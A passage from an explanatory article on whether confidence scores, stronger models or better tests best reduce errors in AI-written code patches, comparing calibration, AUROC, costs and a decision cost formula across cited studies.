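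Rescaling corrected the probabilities without improving the ranking. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected probabilities are still useful under the cost rule. The raw scores average 73%, so a typical patch appears to have a 27% chance of error, and the team reviews it. But the true error rate is 65%, and at that rate a review costs 17 and a refusal costs 10. After rescaling, the team would rightly refuse most of the patches, but it still couldn't pick out the good ones.

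Agreement between models was no better as a guide. All three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The scores that work best on single functions are harder to compute for patches. One attempt at a SWE-bench Pro task can take about 15 minutes, so ten extra samples can add about two and a half hours of total run time. Comparing their behaviour also requires setting up and running the whole project for each sample.

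Many faulty patches also leave out something necessary, as the neighbour-only function left out a sorting line. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in Python projects. Of the 101 failures, 76 were omissions. In one task, a function had to reject any value other than `True` or `False`. The agent added the check `not in (True, False)`, which looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the function still accepted 1.

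### A score, a stronger model or better tests

Computing a good confidence score costs money that the team could spend on a better model. The prices and accuracies in Bouchard and colleagues' study allow a comparison for Python, again with normal curves and a threshold that lets 10% of wrong programs pass:

| | Cost per task | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | $0.0002 | 100% | 49% |
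| GPT-4o-mini with functional entropy | $0.004–0.011 | 35% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | $0.002 | 100% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro alone | $0.009 | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with functional entropy | $0.023–0.044 | 53% | 2.5% |

Adding a score to GPT-4o-mini makes little sense here. Gemini-2.5-Flash without a score has a slightly lower error rate, answers every task and costs less. Bouchard and colleagues likewise recommend changing the model when base accuracy is too low. The case for a score is stronger with Gemini-2.5-Flash, because switching to Gemini-2.5-Pro lowers the error rate only to 9%, while functional entropy lowers it to about 2.5% for half of the programs. Newer models and prices will change these figures, but a team can repeat the calculation with its own numbers.

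For agents, a stronger model may matter even more. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 18 models solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro. A filter that passes 10% of the weakest model's wrong patches would need an AUROC of about 0.81 to bring the error rate among accepted patches down to the strongest model's 10.6%, and it would accept only a third of the weakest model's patches. The single estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before, during and after the agents' work had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.64.

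Better tests can help more than either, if the team can get them. Guo and colleagues had six language models judge patches with different kinds of evidence. Two of the models judged all 122 patches correctly when given the official test results, but those tests also defined which patches were correct, so the models had nearly been given the answer. The researchers then replaced the official tests with static checks and model-written tests, keeping only tests that failed before the patch. This caught 76% of faulty patches but rejected 66% of correct ones. Most of the wrong rejections occurred when the checks were inconclusive and a language model had to decide.

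The cost rule shows how much these false alarms matter. Suppose an automatic check costs $k$, catches a share $c$ of wrong programs and rejects a share $w$ of correct ones, and every rejection costs as much as a refusal. Its expected cost is

$$k + (1-c)\,pL + \bigl(cp + w(1-p)\bigr)D.$$

With $L = 100$, $D = 10$ and a price of 0.5, a check with $c = 0.76$ and $w = 0.66$ beats both release and refusal only when the error probability is between about 9.5% and 11.6%. At the same price, a check that caught every error and rejected no correct program would beat both from about 0.6% to 95%.
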